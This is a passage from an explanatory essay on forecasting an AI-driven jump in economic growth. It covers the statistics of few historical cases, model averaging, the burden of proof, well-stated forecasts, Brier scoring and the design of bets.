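Adding the brain case narrows the interval greatly, mostly because the critical value of t drops from 12.7 to 4.30. So the only row that supports a forecast of days or weeks depends on treating the brain size of the largest animals as if it were an economy.

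Assuming a bell curve strongly affects the ends of these intervals but has much less effect on the middle. Suppose only that the next case comes from the same source as the first two. It is then equally likely to be the smallest, the middle or the largest of the three, so it has a one-in-three chance of falling between the first two. Assuming a bell curve gives exactly the same answer. Two cases therefore leave a two-in-three chance that the next speed-up falls outside their range.

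The cases are not really independent either, because both speed-ups are calculated from farming's doubling time. If farming output doubled every 450 years instead of 909, which is possible given the weak population figures, the two speed-ups become 8.9 and 6.2 doublings. The gap between them grows from 0.7 to 2.7 doublings, so they no longer match closely.

### Choices that come before the calculation

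A forecaster has already made several choices before putting any number into the formula, and the interval takes no account of them.

The estimate depends on which eras are counted. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson called the next jump at least the third and "perhaps the fifth, depending on how you count". He also left out fire, writing and computers, because they didn't change the growth rate. Leaving them out is reasonable when estimating how large a jump would be if it happened, but it is a mistake when estimating how likely AI is to cause one, because it removes all the great inventions that didn't.

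The estimate also depends on the baseline, the doubling time assigned to the present economy. If it is 15 years instead of 6.3, the shift to industry doubled the growth rate 5.9 times instead of 7.2. The interval for three cases then widens from 50–650-fold to about 4–4,500-fold. With only the two economic cases, it runs from a 35,000-fold slowdown to a 500-million-fold speed-up, which is too wide to limit the estimate usefully.

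Estimates of timing also depend on how time is measured. As the comparison of clocks showed, the same two past transitions imply that another by 2100 is almost impossible if time is measured in years, but almost certain if it is measured in total output.

The last choice is whether to fit separate growth modes, which give a speed-up factor, or a single accelerating curve, which gives a date. AI Impacts found that date to be unstable. Roodman spent a long time building the best-developed version of the single curve, but in his account for Open Philanthropy he doubted that it had given him much insight into the future.

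A forecaster can handle these choices honestly by making them before seeing the results, or by publishing the estimate under every reasonable combination. The second option is more practical here because everyone in the field has already seen the data.

### Averaging over rival models

When several models are plausible, a forecaster can give each one a weight and average their probabilities, but should not average their point estimates. If one model predicts a doubling time of two weeks and another predicts four years, the average is about two years, which is unlikely under either model.

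Suppose the question is whether output would double at least once a month after a growth jump. The first two probabilities in this table come from the intervals above. The third, for a model based on how fast factories can copy themselves, is illustrative, and so are the weights.

| Model | Chance of monthly doubling | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-mode fit, with the brain case | 95% | 20% | 19% |
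| Four-term fit | 27% | 30% | 8% |
| Physical limits on building machines | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Average | | | About 30% |

With equal weights, the average would be 42%. A critic who thinks 30% is wrong can now point to the weight or probability they dispute.

Weights should change when one model predicts new data better than another. Suppose a forecaster starts with equal confidence in the two historical fits, and the growth seen since 2000 was twice as likely under the four-term fit. That fit's weight rises from one-half to two-thirds, and the weighted average of the two estimates falls from 61% to 50%.

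A forecaster should also give some weight to the possibility that every model on the list is wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows why this matters most for very small probabilities. An expert's calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If the chance of a mistake in the argument is much larger than the calculated probability, we learn little from the calculation. The paper's test case was the risk from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator.

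The same reasoning applies to the claim that a growth jump by 2100 has a 0.007% chance, which comes from counting transitions per year. Counting them per doubling of output gives about 20%. If there is just a 1% chance that this second method is right, the overall chance is about 0.2%, thirty times the original figure. No one should be 99% sure that counting per year is right, so even 0.2% is too low.

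### Who has to prove what

Many people feel that a claim as strange as monthly doubling needs exceptionally good evidence. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky tries to quantify this feeling. He suggests that a claim seems "too wild" when some simple way of looking at it makes it very unlikely. If a founder says that her company will be the next Google, we can get a starting probability from the huge number of start-ups that did not become one. The burden of proof is the evidence needed to move from that probability to the founder's claim.

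Different ways of framing the same claim give very different starting probabilities. Karnofsky considers the idea that this is the most important century in history. Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, a random century has between a one-in-1,000 and a one-in-100,000 chance of being the most important. His own estimate is 15% to 30%, so if he starts from those odds, he needs very strong evidence to defend it.

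Karnofsky then looks at how long people have been trying to build advanced AI. If they had failed for thousands of years, success this century would be unlikely. But serious work began only in 1956, so the coming decades will contain a large share of all the effort ever made. A report that uses little more than this information gives a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2100. Karnofsky's estimate for AI that could automate scientific progress is about two-thirds. To get from 20% to two-thirds, he needs evidence that is eight times as likely if such AI is coming this century as if it isn't. That is strong evidence, but ordinary facts about AI could provide it.

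The strength of evidence needed to support a growth jump by 2100 depends almost entirely on whether time is counted in doublings of the economy or in years. Counting in doublings gives a starting probability of 20%, so reaching even odds takes evidence that is four times as likely if a jump is coming as if it isn't. If the count is in years, the starting probability is 0.007% and the evidence must be about 13,500 times as likely. People who demand extraordinary proof are usually counting in years, though they rarely say so, and that method fits the historical record badly.

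Skeptics who are certain that growth will stay near 3% until 2100 also have a forecast to defend, and its probability under the doubling clock is only about 80%. However, Karnofsky thinks today's steady growth is a good reason to doubt forecasts of transformative AI by 2036. A forecaster who expects a jump that soon has to explain why so little of it is visible in output.

### "If the pattern holds"

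In his 2000 paper, Hanson concluded that dramatic change seems likely if history is a series of exponential growth modes and if the next transition resembles earlier ones. His abstract adds the condition that a faster mode is possible. In his 2008 blog post, he stated the week-to-month doubling time without repeating these conditions, though he wrote only that the statistics "suggest" a jump is perhaps overdue.

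The claim that the economy would double in weeks if Hanson's pattern held is much weaker than the claim that the pattern will probably hold. A person can be confident of the first claim and still think that the pattern is an accident. A critic who shows that the pattern is unreliable therefore has not refuted Hanson's arithmetic, but a defender needs more than correct arithmetic to show that the forecast is likely.

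The three-case calculation gives a 95% probability that output will double at least monthly after a jump, if the pattern holds. Hanson estimates a 50% to 75% chance that it does. If monthly doubling has a 5% chance when the pattern fails, its overall probability after a jump is 50% to 73%. If the chance of a jump is 21%, as in the illustrative middle case used earlier, the probability of ever seeing monthly doubling is 10% to 15%.

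Erdil's essay for Metaculus, *phase transitions and agi*, draws a conclusion that fits its evidence. The economy doubled a similar number of times in each past growth mode, and Erdil concludes only that it wouldn't be surprising if the present one ended early. Two cases can support that claim because it rules out very little.

### One bad claim and one better one

An example of a badly stated claim is "History proves that growth explodes whenever a new technology changes the world, so AI will soon have the economy doubling every two weeks."

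No observation could prove this claim wrong, because "soon" has no end date and the speaker doesn't say what has to happen first. They state the two weeks as a fact, with no range, although the figure comes from one curve, one baseline and a handful of cases. By saying "history proves," the speaker hides that the cases were selected and that most important technologies, including writing and electricity, were not followed by a jump of this size.

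A defensible statement names the event, the date, the conditions, the range, the sources of the number and the evidence that would change it. The example below uses the same illustrative inputs as the earlier middle case:

> There is about a 20% chance that, before 2100, world output grows by more than 30% in a year, less than 20 years after it last grew by under 5%. This excludes recovery from a slump and assumes that no catastrophe wrecks the economy first. I multiplied a 70% chance that advanced AI arrives in time, a 50% chance that such AI causes explosive growth, and a 60% chance that the transition is quick. All three are judgements, and other reasonable choices give anything from 4% to 57%. If the jump happens, output at its fastest will probably take between two months and two years to double. That range comes from estimates of how fast automated industry could build more of itself,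 and there are too few past growth jumps to narrow it. I would raise the 20% if robots began doing most factory and construction work for less than workers' wages, and lower it below 10% if they had done so for ten years and world growth was still under 5%.

This is much longer and less exciting than the first claim, but readers can dispute specific parts of it. Someone who thinks robots will remain clumsy can lower the 70%, and someone who expects slow building permits can lower the 60%. The last two sentences also commit the forecaster in advance, which makes contrary evidence harder to explain away.

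The range from 4% to 57% is too wide to give a precise probability, but it excludes two common views, that a jump is nearly certain and that it is too unlikely to plan for.

### Keeping score

Forecasters often grade probabilities with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 20% forecast of a growth jump scores 0.04 if there is no jump and 0.64 if there is one. A 1% forecast scores almost zero if there is no jump and 0.98 if there is one.

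A single outcome can't show whose estimate was better, and we will see only one outcome for this century. Suppose the true chance is 20%, and one forecaster says 20% while another says 10%. The better forecaster's squared error is lower by an average of only 0.01 per question, and chance typically moves the difference between their scores on each question by about eight times that much. It would take roughly 250 independent questions to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence.

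So we have to score forecasters on smaller questions that will be settled sooner, and these are useful only if people with different views of the jump answer them differently. Suppose people who expect a jump by 2050 give a 60% chance that the cost of robot labour will halve by 2030, while people who don't expect one give it 10%. If the cost does halve, an observer who had thought the two views equally likely should become about 86% confident in the first. If it doesn't, her confidence in the first should fall to about 31%. The forecasters have to publish both numbers beforehand, because afterwards nearly everyone will say they expected the result.

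The main forecast should also change as time passes. If a 21% chance of a jump by 2100 is spread evenly over the remaining years, it should fall to about 15% by 2050 if no jump has happened and there is no other new evidence. Someone who still says 21% in 2050 needs to name the evidence that justifies the higher number. A forecaster who puts most of the chance in the next 20 years should lower the estimate much faster if no jump happens.

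### Why a fair bet is hard to arrange

A bet would give people a reason to be accurate, but someone who wins an ordinary bet by predicting explosive growth may have little use for the money. One solution is for the skeptic to pay the believer $1,000 today, and for the believer to repay a larger sum in 20 years if there has been no explosive growth.

If both could safely earn 3% a year after inflation, the $1,000 would grow to $1,806 over that time. A skeptic who gives explosive growth a 2% chance, and would have no use for the money if it happened, needs a repayment of at least $1,843. A believer who gives it a 20% chance, and would also have no use for the money in that case, would agree to repay up to $2,258. Any repayment between those two amounts would seem fair to both.

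But the skeptic also has to worry that the believer won't pay. If there is a 1% chance each year that he goes bankrupt or disappears, she needs about $2,253, which uses up almost the whole range. The bet is then mostly a judgement of his credit. They could put the repayment in a locked account, but that would remove the believer's reason to bet, which was to have the money while it was still useful.

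Settling the bet could be just as difficult, because statisticians revise growth figures and the result can depend on the price index. A bet should name the statistical agency, the index and the date after which revisions no longer count. It also needs a rule for what happens if the agency stops publishing, which is quite likely in some of the scenarios the bet covers.

Bets on early indicators avoid most of these problems. Two people can bet on the price of an hour of robot labour in 2030 or on world growth passing 5% before 2035, and the winner will still want the money. Such a bet would not settle their disagreement about the jump itself, but each would have to say what their view implies for the next few years.
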